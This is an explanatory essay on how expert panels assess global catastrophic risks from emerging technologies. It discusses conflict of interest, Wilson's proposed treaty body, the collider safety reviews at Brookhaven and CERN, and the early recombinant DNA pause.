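# Expert review bodies for dangerous emerging technologies: who sits on them, how independent they are, and whether scientists can judge their own risks

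## What is an expert review body, and what could it be given power to do?

An expert review body, or "panel" for short, is a standing or temporary group of specialists appointed by a government, an international organisation or a scientific academy to assess a risk for decision-makers. Governments use panels to assess pesticides, food additives and climate change. Global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction, is harder to assess. Authors differ widely on how many deaths an event must cause to qualify. The lawyer Grant Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), cites a rule of thumb under which an event that killed ten thousand people would not count and one that killed ten million would. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic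 Governance*, require the plausible loss of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people.

Several technologies now in development might carry risks of this size. Wilson lists bioengineering, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, which is the making of materials and machines at the scale of billionths of a metre. In each field, most of the people who know the technology best are also building it. They have a stake in what a review panel finds, but a panel that leaves them out may miss something important. Rhodes and Kemp mapped the treaties and institutions relevant to hazards from pandemics to asteroids, and found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them.

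### Judging a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment means judging how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management means deciding what risk is acceptable and what to do about it. A National Research Council committee drew this distinction for the US agencies that regulate cancer-causing chemicals in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report's chapter on method, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, describes four steps. For a solvent, an assessor asks whether it causes cancer, how the number of cancers rises with the dose, and who breathes it in and how much, then combines the answers to estimate the number of cases. The committee left it to the risk manager to decide whether that number is tolerable and whether a ban is worth its cost, because these are questions of value.

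The line between estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable is blurred, because an expert's leanings can affect the estimate itself. Toxicologists give animals high doses because low doses produce too few tumours to count. Even the largest experiment the committee knew of, which used 24,000 animals, was designed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by one per cent. Regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate risks that small, an assessor has to extend a curve below the data, and several curves fit the data reasonably well but imply very different risks at low doses. Someone has to choose between them, partly on biological grounds and partly on judgement. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are not even high-dose data to start from.

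In food safety, governments separate the job of assessing risks from the job of deciding how to manage them. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the intergovernmental body that sets international food standards, leaves assessment to expert groups run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies, and makes the management decisions itself. According to the Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), this separation protects the scientific integrity of the assessment, prevents confusion over who does what and reduces conflicts of interest. The experts must set out their uncertainties and record minority opinions, and the Commission decides what to do given that uncertainty. The two groups still have to communicate, because the risk managers frame the question and may ask how the risk would change under different rules.

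### Conflict of interest, bias and independence

A conflict of interest is an interest that could impair a person's judgement in a given role, whether or not it does. A toxicologist who owns shares in the firm that makes a solvent has a conflict of interest from the day she joins the panel reviewing it, even if later evidence shows that her estimate of the risk was right. Bias is an actual distortion of judgement, and it can occur without a financial interest. For example, a colleague on the panel might own no shares but have handled solvents for thirty years without coming to harm, and so consistently put their risks at a tenth of the true size. A declaration of shareholdings would not reveal that bias.

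The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of a 2009 report on medicine, makes the same separation. A finding that someone has a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person. People with conflicts often reply that others should look at their motives or the quality of their decisions. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that people competent to check a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The second point matters especially for a global catastrophe, which may leave no opportunity to check afterwards.

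"Bias" can also mean any strongly held point of view, whether or not it leads to error. The IPCC (2024), the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, uses the word this way, and deals with such views by putting authors with different perspectives on the same team.

Interests can be financial, intellectual or institutional. Financial interests, such as shares, consulting fees, patents and grants, are the easiest to see. The National Academies explain that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and they do not assume that it corrupts more than other interests do. An intellectual interest is a stake in one's own published views, career or field. An institutional interest belongs to the employer. For example, a laboratory that has spent billions on a machine has a stake in whether it is judged safe, and its staff may share that stake without owning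 anything.

Definitions of conflict of interest differ on intellectual interests. The National Academies count the desire for advancement and recognition among the interests that can create a conflict. The IPCC asks its authors to disclose significant professional interests, but it also ties conflict of interest to "a direct and material gain" and does not count a sincere view from which the holder gains nothing. A scientist who has no shares or patents, but whose research programme would end if the panel found it dangerous, could have a conflict under the National Academies' definition but does not clearly have one under the IPCC's. This scientist is probably the typical candidate for a panel on an emerging technology.

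A review panel needs to be independent of those who build the technology, meaning companies, laboratories, their funders and the research community around them. It also needs to be independent of states, which nominate members, fund the panel, and may want a technology for themselves or want a rival's stopped. A panel of civil servants might have no ties to industry and still not be independent of states. Disclosure (declaring one's interests) and recusal (stepping out of a discussion or vote because of them) can deal with a shareholding, but they do little about a government that nominates only loyal candidates. The IPCC addresses part of that problem with a rule that people who prepare a report should avoid being in a position to approve their own text on behalf of a government.

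### From summaries to bans

How much a panel's independence matters depends on its powers. The least powerful panels only summarise evidence. The IPCC assesses research on climate change and is supposed to stay neutral on policy, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar task. Other panels review a single project and recommend for or against it. When scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread among ferrets in 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing the method. Wilson points out that the board had no legal power to stop publication.

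A panel's work can also lead to duties for states. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, a Chemical Review Committee recommends chemicals for a list. Importing countries receive information about each listed chemical and decide whether to let it in. Under the Stockholm Convention, which covers pollutants that persist in the environment, listing can require states to end a chemical's production and use. In both cases, the committee's recommendation has no legal effect until the member states act on it.

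The power to license or ban is among the strongest a review body could have. National regulators use it routinely, and Wilson wants to give it to an international body.

### Wilson's treaty

Wilson argues for a treaty that covers every country, because a catastrophe that begins in one country can reach all of them, and strict rules in one place push the work elsewhere. Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human, threatened to move to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. States may also fear that rules binding only themselves will hand the industry to competitors, or they may cut safety measures to win a race. Wilson prefers a single treaty for all three technologies, because they increasingly overlap and because scientists will probably uncover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

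Wilson's proposed treaty would create a "body of experts" with general regulatory authority in every member state. It is modeled on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces detailed regulations under laws Congress has passed. The body could require permits, restrict product designs, set laboratory safety rules, demand reports and impact statements, punish violators whether or not they had caused harm, and ban a technology outright.

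The body's members would be scientists, lawyers, government authorities, civil society representatives and other experts. Wilson would require a special qualification in nanotechnology, bioengineering or AI, arguing that only specialists can handle complicated cases as the science advances. The government members would need to know various domestic legal systems as well as one of the technologies. Civil society representatives would tell the others what level of risk the public finds acceptable and argue for the views that emerged from public meetings. Wilson gives two selection criteria, expertise and fair geographic representation, but no rule on conflicts of interest. This omission is odd, because much of the argument for the body is that scientists cannot be trusted to judge their own work, and the required specialists would come from the same fields.

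The body would act on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty about a serious hazard can justify protective measures. States have written weak forms of this principle into many treaties. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, states should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone action, but this wording doesn't require them to act. Wilson wants a version that does, and builds it in steps.

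1. The body examines a technology and asks whether the available data give "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk exceeds the acceptable level. The test comes from the European Commission's guidance on precaution.
2. If the answer is yes, specific duties follow for every member state. They might restrict the technology or prohibit it until researchers know more.
3. The burden of proof then shifts. The technology's proponents must rebut the concern if they want to continue.

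Wilson's example is a swarm of microscopic robots that would search for oil underground. The review body only has to show reasonable grounds for concern, not that the robots are dangerous. The developers then have to answer those concerns.

Wilson offers two rules for cases where no amount of research will yield a probability. The body could work out how to prevent an extremely bad worst case, however unlikely, and states would have to take those measures if the cost was modest. One such measure might be an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Alternatively, the body could restrict the technology until evidence showed that any harm would stay below the catastrophic level. For instance, Wilson would bar scientists from synthesising certain highly lethal viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine could prevent deaths on a global scale.

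States could override the body's decisions if a majority, or two-thirds, of the parties voted against them. To change the treaty itself, the body would draft a resolution, which would bind all parties only if a majority, or two-thirds, voted for it. Adding a new technology to the treaty counts as such a change, so the body would have more power over the technologies the drafters already knew about than over those they had not foreseen.

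### Would states agree to it?

Governments have resisted much smaller concessions. In May 2025 the parties to the Rotterdam Convention again failed to list chrysotile, a form of asbestos that the World Health Organization recognises as a carcinogen. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service for environmental talks, recorded that the expert committee had recommended the listing and that it had been on the agenda for 20 years. Some major producers would not agree to it. A listing would have required exporters to get an importing country's informed consent, but it would not have banned chrysotile. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* reports that a single party can block a listing, and names Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria as the states that did so at an earlier meeting.

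Something stranger happened to the pesticide chlorpyrifos during the same fortnight of talks. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate its production and use, while the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to put it on their list, as can be seen in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Toxicology alone can hardly explain that. The rule for turning an expert recommendation into an obligation matters as well, and here Wilson's proposal departs furthest from existing practice. Imagine a treaty with 150 members, all of them voting:

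| Rule | If states do nothing, the expert finding | States needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Any party can block, as with a Rotterdam listing | has no effect | 1 |
| Two-thirds must approve | has no effect | 51 |
| Wilson's override, simple majority | takes effect | 76 |
| Wilson's override, two-thirds | takes effect | 100 |

States have sometimes ceded the kind of power described in the second row. Wilson notes that under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can tighten the limits on ozone-depleting substances. States have also accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is overseen by an organisation that Rhodes and Kemp describe as having about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. But states refused such power in biology, one of Wilson's three fields. For biological weapons, Rhodes and Kemp found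 a support unit of three people and no system of verification, after negotiations for one collapsed in the early 2000s.

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) concede that governments suffer from "treaty fatigue", and that political will might come only from relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe. Wilson's own reasoning raises a further difficulty. If work moves to unregulated countries, every state that stays out weakens the treaty, and giving the body harsher powers gives states more reason to stay out.

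### False alarms and outside pressure

A review body that acts on grounds for concern will sometimes stop safe technologies. Suppose, hypothetically, that it reviews 1,000 technologies, one of which is dangerous. If it always catches that one and wrongly raises concern about 5 per cent of the rest, it will halt about 50 harmless technologies for each dangerous one. That may still be worthwhile when the dangerous one could kill millions, but the harm done depends on how long the 50 stay halted. If their developers can clear them by running a few tests, they are only delayed. Wilson, however, observes that catastrophic risks are almost never testable, since nobody may let them happen. If developers must prove safety and no test exists, a pause can become a permanent ban.

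Wilson would hold back the synthesis of lethal viruses until a vaccine exists. But Wilson also reports that many scientists defended the engineered H5N1 virus as necessary for developing a remedy in case the natural virus mutated. If they were right, the rule would forbid the research that could satisfy it. The failsafe rule is softened by a limit to modest costs, but Wilson does not apply that limit to bans.

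Giving a panel more power also exposes it to more pressure. In the chemicals treaties the experts only recommend, so those who dislike a finding can fight it among the governments. Giulia Carlini complained in an interview with Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, that states negotiating under the Stockholm Convention had added exemptions that its expert committee never discussed. That is a loss, but the committee's recommendation remains on record, and anyone can compare it with what the states did. Under Wilson's override rule, the panel's finding is the decision unless most governments overturn it. A company or ministry that wants a different result then has strong reason to try to influence who sits on the panel, who pays for it, and what its members hear. This is a prediction, since no international panel has held such power over these technologies, but it seems a safe one.

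The body would also decide what risk is acceptable and then write the rules, a combination of roles that the Codex Commission separated. Wilson's safeguards are the civil society members, a period of public comment before major decisions, and the override. Combining the roles does not by itself rule out the proposal. The 1983 committee, which studied agencies including Wilson's model, the EPA, considered separating assessment from regulation but recommended no radical reorganisation. The chairman of the National Research Council summarised the committee's finding as being that the basic problem was incomplete data, and moving the assessors to a separate organisation would not supply the missing data. This is also a problem for Wilson's proposal, because a new treaty body would know no more than earlier panels, while much more would depend on its guesses.

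### The case for advice, and Wilson's reply

All of this favours a body that only advises. States can join without giving anything up. The scientists can report what they believe without also closing down an industry, and governments, some of which answer to voters, still choose what risk is acceptable. Advice can also have large effects. Wilson and Baum credit the IPCC with helping to spark the climate treaties. But an advisory body has no other power to fall back on if people stop believing it. The IAP, a network of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict of interest can undermine the report of a fully competent panel, and that the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts.

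Wilson replies that advice fails where it is most needed. States are less likely to follow non-binding terms, and when a danger can spread from one laboratory to the whole world, protection is only as good as that of the most careless country. The bird flu researchers had withheld their data when Wilson wrote, but the next group might not. The US advisory board in that case also made recommendations on training and education, but it addressed them to scientists at federally funded institutions, while the number of private laboratories grew. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider, its own scientists had written almost all of the safety reports, and the courts turned away the outsiders who sued. Wilson concludes that independent assessment should be mandatory for any technology that might cause a global catastrophe.

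That last demand is far more modest than the treaty built around it, because an independent assessment can be compulsory even if the assessors cannot ban anything. The override rule could also work without the heavy penalties. Wilson suggests elsewhere in the proposal that dangerous laboratories should register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors. A treaty could let an expert finding trigger only those duties, unless a majority of states voted it down. A mistaken finding would then create some extra paperwork, and no single government could block a correct one for twenty years.

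## How did physicists judge whether their own experiments could destroy the Earth?

At least three times, physicists have had to ask whether an experiment they were planning could end life on Earth. They did so before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island started a new collider in 2000, and before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Each time, the assessors came from the project or from the circle of physicists around it, and they found no danger. Hardly any physicist thinks they were wrong, but there is dispute about how they reached their answer and whether the same procedure would have caught a real danger.

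### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction could run through the whole atmosphere. In a laboratory report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found no reason to expect the reaction to spread, and thought it even less likely to consume the atmosphere. But they allowed for a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted more work done because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds their case convincing but points out that they never put a number on the risk.

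In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the senior physicists of the wartime project. Compton reportedly told her that he would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure, and in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the theoretical work, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive and gave no basis for any probability, because no plausible explosion could reach the conditions needed for such a catastrophe. He suggested that Compton had made up the three in a million "off the top of his head", and said it was "far, far too large".

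Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, Compton had decided privately what chance of killing everyone was acceptable, and compared it with a probability that nobody had calculated. The assessors worked in secret, during a war, for the laboratory building the bomb, so no outsider could check the physics or the threshold.

Bethe and Compton viewed the same physics differently, and the same difference appears in both collider cases. A theorist who is sure that the laws of nature forbid an event sees no probability to estimate, but the person deciding whether to permit the experiment wants to know how much confidence the theorist can justify.

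### Brookhaven's collider

Physicists at Berkeley held a smaller review in 1978. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how an associate director of the laboratory there recruited a committee, and sat on it, to assess whether an accelerator called the Bevalac could create super-dense matter that would swallow the Earth. After a day and a half, the seven members agreed that it could not. One reason was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. The Bevalac had already been colliding light nuclei for about three years. The one-page report hardly circulated, and when Kapusta asked for a copy decades later, the director's office had no record of it.

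The Brookhaven case was public from the start. The laboratory had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together and recreate the state of matter just after the Big Bang. In 1999 readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it could not, but that the collisions might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. Some types of strangelet could absorb the nuclei around them and grow until they had converted the whole planet into strange matter. Wilczek called this implausible, and newspapers reported it.

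Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then appointed a panel of four: Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss. Few people knew more about the subject. Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strange matter, and Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator and found none. But all four held grants from the Department of Energy, which owned the collider. Richard Posner, a federal judge, later charged that every member either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for theoretical work, and that "career concerns can influence judgment in areas of scientific uncertainty". Legal scholar Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes an interview that Jaffe gave to MIT's student newspaper while the panel was still at work. Jaffe said that a director faced with "an absurd safety question" had to take it seriously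 because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set out the argument in its final form in 2000. They dismissed black holes because gravity would be absurdly weak in the collisions. Their main subject was strangelets, and they pointed out that a disaster would require four things at once:

- strange matter is stable in bulk
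- very small lumps of it last long enough to matter
- collisions like RHIC's can make such lumps
- the lumps carry a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones

There were theoretical reasons to doubt each condition, especially the last two. For a disaster to happen, several independent arguments would all have to be wrong. The physicists considered this theoretical case sufficient on its own.

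They added evidence from the Moon, which works like this. Suppose that nature has run the experiment N times on the lunar surface and the Moon has survived. Then the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1 in N. RHIC would make about 200 billion collisions in its planned ten years, so its total risk is at most about 200 billion divided by N. The difficulty is deciding which lunar collisions count. Cosmic rays contain far more iron than gold, and far more slow nuclei than fast ones. The authors also assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely than one made at RHIC to come to rest intact. The results, with the number of deaths that each limit would allow on average among six billion people, were:

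| Lunar collisions accepted as a fair test | Effective number | Upper limit on RHIC's risk | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion | about 0.1 |
| Gold or similar hitting iron, same energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold or similar hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | no limit | no limit |

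The more closely a lunar collision resembles those at RHIC, the less evidence the Moon provides. Jaffe and colleagues favoured the top row because they thought iron was nearly as good a test as gold and expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. Both judgements are reasonable, but they come from the same body of theory that evidence from the Moon was supposed to test.

### A second opinion from CERN

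Three physicists connected with CERN examined the same question that autumn. They had their own interest in the outcome. Johnson points out that CERN was planning a similar experiment and might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. But a finding of danger would also have threatened CERN's plans.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, identified a weakness in the lunar argument. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might be left almost at rest. On the Moon a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. They therefore based their estimate on deep space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head-on. A slow strangelet made there would drift into a gas cloud, end up inside a new star and convert it to strange matter, in an explosion resembling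 a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if there were 50% more. This gave an upper limit on the risk of about 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned life.

Jaffe and colleagues then found a flaw in that argument. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star could form. It would then have time to do harm on Earth without leaving any astronomical evidence. They thought this contrived, but conceded that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" existed. On the assumptions they preferred, the same stellar evidence gave a limit below 1 in 10²¹. Astronomy could therefore provide an extremely low limit or none at all, depending on the physics assumed.

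### The wording the Brookhaven authors withdrew

The first version of the Brookhaven report, finished in September 1999, was less guarded. One of its lunar limits was then only 1 in 10,000, which the report described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It also described the CERN group's limit as 100 million times below what safety required. Kent objected to both statements. A limit 100 million times larger than the CERN group's would be consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed within five years. Dar and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". A limit of 2 in a billion per year reaches certainty after 500 million years, so it could not show that a run that long was safe.

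Kent later guessed at how four able physicists came to call a risk of 1 in 10,000 comfortable. They may have reasoned that if RHIC were nearly certain to cause a disaster, the Moon would have been exposed to some 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, and its survival would be almost impossible. That reasoning is correct, but it rules out only a near-certain disaster. If RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to about one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none.

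After hearing from Kent, the authors removed the reassuring phrases, tightened the calculation tenfold, wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and thanked Kent in print. The correction fixed the science but came too late for public policy, because the government, as Kent understood it, had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text. Kent had also mistakenly doubled the worst lunar limit to 1 in 5,000, and corrected the figure in 2015 after Johnson, a law professor, failed to reproduce it.

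### How small is small enough?

All of these limits are risk bounds, which are upper limits on a probability, not estimates of it. If a factory has sold 1,000 kettles and none has exploded, the chance that a kettle explodes is probably no more than a few in 1,000, but it may well be zero. Kent accepts that if current theory is right, the risk at RHIC was exactly zero. He disputes the claim, made by Dar and colleagues and at first by the Brookhaven authors, that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. To test that claim, he asks whether anyone would go ahead with the experiment if the risk were known to be as high as the bound.

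With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders, even though most people ignore a 2 in 100 million chance of their own death, which is comparable to an American's yearly risk from sharks. Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. He relies on two common principles of risk analysis: people rationally pay to avoid large gambles, as when they buy insurance, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Alvaro De Rújula, of the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

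Kent then applies existing safety policy to the risk of a global catastrophe. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk from an accident until it fell below one in a million per year. Such an accident might kill about five people. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger, so a consistent policy would require the risk of an event that killed everyone to be a billion times smaller, below 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a million billion) per year. If the policy also counted the future people who would never live, perhaps 10¹⁷ over the remaining life of the Earth, the limit would fall to 10⁻²².

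Kent addresses several objections to his calculation. One is that it leaves out the benefits of research. He grants that this is partly fair, but replies that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", by which a man-made risk is tolerable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an impact, around one in a billion per year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that many more die naturally.

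The CERN group's bound misses Kent's standard by a factor of two million. The bound that Jaffe and colleagues preferred meets it easily if iron is as good a test as gold, lower energies are more dangerous, and strangelets last long enough to reach a star. A risk analyst can show what standard to apply, but somebody who understands strange matter has to judge whether those assumptions hold. Kent takes account of this in his proposal, which is to agree on acceptable bounds in advance and research the danger well before the experiment, with experts who have no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate.

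### The LHC's changing safety case

For the LHC, the main worry was black holes. CERN chose its own assessors both times. In 2007 its management set up a group of five physicists, mostly from its own Theory Division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the technical paper the group relied on. His co-author, Steven Giddings, did not work for CERN but had an approved visit there coming up. By then CERN had spent at least $8 billion on the machine, according to Wilson.

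Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the argument for safety changed:

1. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions.
2. In 2003 a CERN study group answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it.
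3. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano argued that even black holes that did not evaporate would be harmless. In some scenarios they would grow too slowly to matter. In the others, cosmic rays should already have destroyed certain white dwarfs, which are dense burnt-out stars that astronomers can still see.

Drawing on this work, John Ellis and four colleagues found "no basis for any concerns" in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the black hole argument, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of his objections before the LHC started. CERN's standing Scientific Policy Committee carried out the official check and endorsed the result.

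Johnson thinks that when a conclusion survives the loss of its supporting arguments, it looks as if the conclusion came first. This is only partly fair, because physicists ought to replace an argument when somebody breaks it, and the 2008 argument improved on the earlier ones by no longer depending on Hawking radiation. It is more worrying that physicists' stated confidence never dropped in between. Two safety arguments had run into trouble within five years, yet in 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer said that staff were under instruction to describe the probability of disaster as zero, never as very small.

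Ellis gave Johnson's suspicion its best support when he told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had "no scientific motivation" and were "a foregone conclusion". He also said that the physics community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its safety arguments, and that every new speculation met the same reply, that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions without harm. So he may only have meant that the matter was already settled. But the simple version of that reply had failed once before, when Dar and colleagues, writing from CERN, found the flaw in the lunar argument for RHIC.

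Groups further from the calculation also stated the finding more firmly. Giddings and Mangano saw "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group saw no conceivable danger, and the Scientific Policy Committee called the result "proof". Numbers disappeared from the discussion, and when a colleague remarked in 2008 that Ellis had wisely avoided the word "probability", Ellis agreed. One figure still circulated, which Wilson attributes to Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who reportedly put the risk from the LHC at about one in 50 million. Ellis said he had obtained a statement from Rees that Rees had never made an estimate. One in 50 million equals 2 in 100 million, the CERN group's upper limit for RHIC, so the figure may well be RHIC's upper limit repeated as an estimate for the LHC.

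Mangano once publicly cited a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. This was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible, not the chance that the LHC would make one. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have argued that when a calculated chance is that small, much more of the risk comes from a possible error in the reasoning than from the calculated chance itself.

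### Why the lawsuits failed

Opponents of both colliders went to court, but no judge ruled on whether the risk was acceptable. Walter Wagner, one of the *Scientific American* letter writers, sued over RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. In the San Francisco case the government pleaded sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the state without its consent, but the court never ruled on that defense. Johnson explains that the statutes waiving this immunity are poorly suited to such a case. One provides compensation after the harm, which would be useless if the world had been destroyed. Another lets courts review agencies' decisions, but Congress wrote it with regulation in mind and hardly considered experiments that agencies run themselves. The Department of Energy largely regulates its own laboratories, and a proposal in the 1990s to transfer this role to the Nuclear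 Regulatory Commission stalled.

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued again over the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) records that a federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The court held that the American contribution to the machine was too small to count as a major federal action under environmental law. The appeals court added that Wagner had shown only speculative harm, not a "credible threat". CERN had immunity from legal process in its host countries, Switzerland and France. Germany's constitutional court found the feared disasters unsubstantiated, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving reasons.

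The appeals court's test depends on how likely an injury is, not how severe it is, so a claim based on a small chance of killing everyone fails in the same way as one based on a small chance of a broken leg.

A court that reached the merits would have struggled to find neutral witnesses, since by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists do research there. Johnson would have judges examine the assessors' ties, how many judgement calls the safety argument contains, and whether the same experts are as trusting about risks in other fields, because judges can understand these things. The physicist Lisa Randall, for instance, dismissed the danger from the LHC as negligible, but in the same book warned that financial experts have conflicts of interest and neglect unlikely events. Randall admitted to not knowing quite how to reconcile the two. These are sensible grounds for asking more questions,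 but a judge could not use them to determine whether a black hole would grow.

### The physicists' reply, and what a safe outcome shows

The physicists reasonably reply that the case against strangelets rested on several independent arguments. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* noted that data from RHIC later strengthened it. Kapusta, who had joined one of the LHC collaborations, adds that physicists "relish challenging" each other's calculations. To his knowledge, the two experimenters on the Brookhaven panel had never worked in the same collaboration, and the two theorists had not written a paper together before.

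The record largely supports Kapusta. The Brookhaven and CERN groups attacked each other's bounds, and theorists overturned the 1999 assurance about black holes without prompting from a court. Kent is a theoretical physicist, and CERN helped to fund his critique. But physicists get much more credit for refuting a calculation than for asking whether 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable chance of destroying the planet. Neither the panel nor the laboratory's management caught the mistake of treating that risk as acceptable. Expert review can also miss plain technical errors. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst in a test because of a design fault that four engineering reviews had overlooked. The head of the laboratory that built it said they were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces".

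Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous experiments. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested a simpler measure: appointing a second team of experts to try to prove that the experiment is dangerous. This team would have the same expertise but an incentive to find risks. Kapusta, though confident in physicists, thought that having two opposing sides might make sense.

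No disaster has occurred at either collider, but no serious critic expected one. If RHIC's true risk had been 1 in 10,000, it would still have run safely 9,999 times out of 10,000, so a safe run hardly distinguishes that risk from zero. In 2014, Johnson and a colleague asked Brookhaven about upgrades to RHIC that had made many more collisions possible and added new kinds of nuclei. Staff replied that there had been "no issue" so far. On the strangelet theory, however, the damage could take years or centuries to appear.

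A safe outcome also cannot show what the assessors would have done about a real danger, because as far as anyone knows they never faced one. Their mistakes are more informative, because the "comfortable margin", the factor of 100 million and the 500 million years were each too reassuring.

NASA's Cassini mission is a clearer example of a safe outcome following a doubtful risk assessment. Before the probe swung past the Earth in August 1999 carrying plutonium, NASA had estimated a 3 in a trillion chance that software errors would send it off course. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units and the rest used metric.

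## How have biologists judged the dangers of their own research?

Germs have escaped from laboratories, and researchers sometimes die of the diseases they study, so biologists cannot argue, as the collider physicists did, that the laws of nature rule out a disaster. They disagree about how likely an accident or deliberate misuse is, how far the harm would spread, and whose judgment to trust on these questions.

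### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might cause disease if it carried genes from a tumour virus, for example. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues raised this worry, and then organised a committee under the US National Academy of Sciences. Its first members, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, included James Watson, David Baltimore and Daniel Nathans, all leading molecular biologists.

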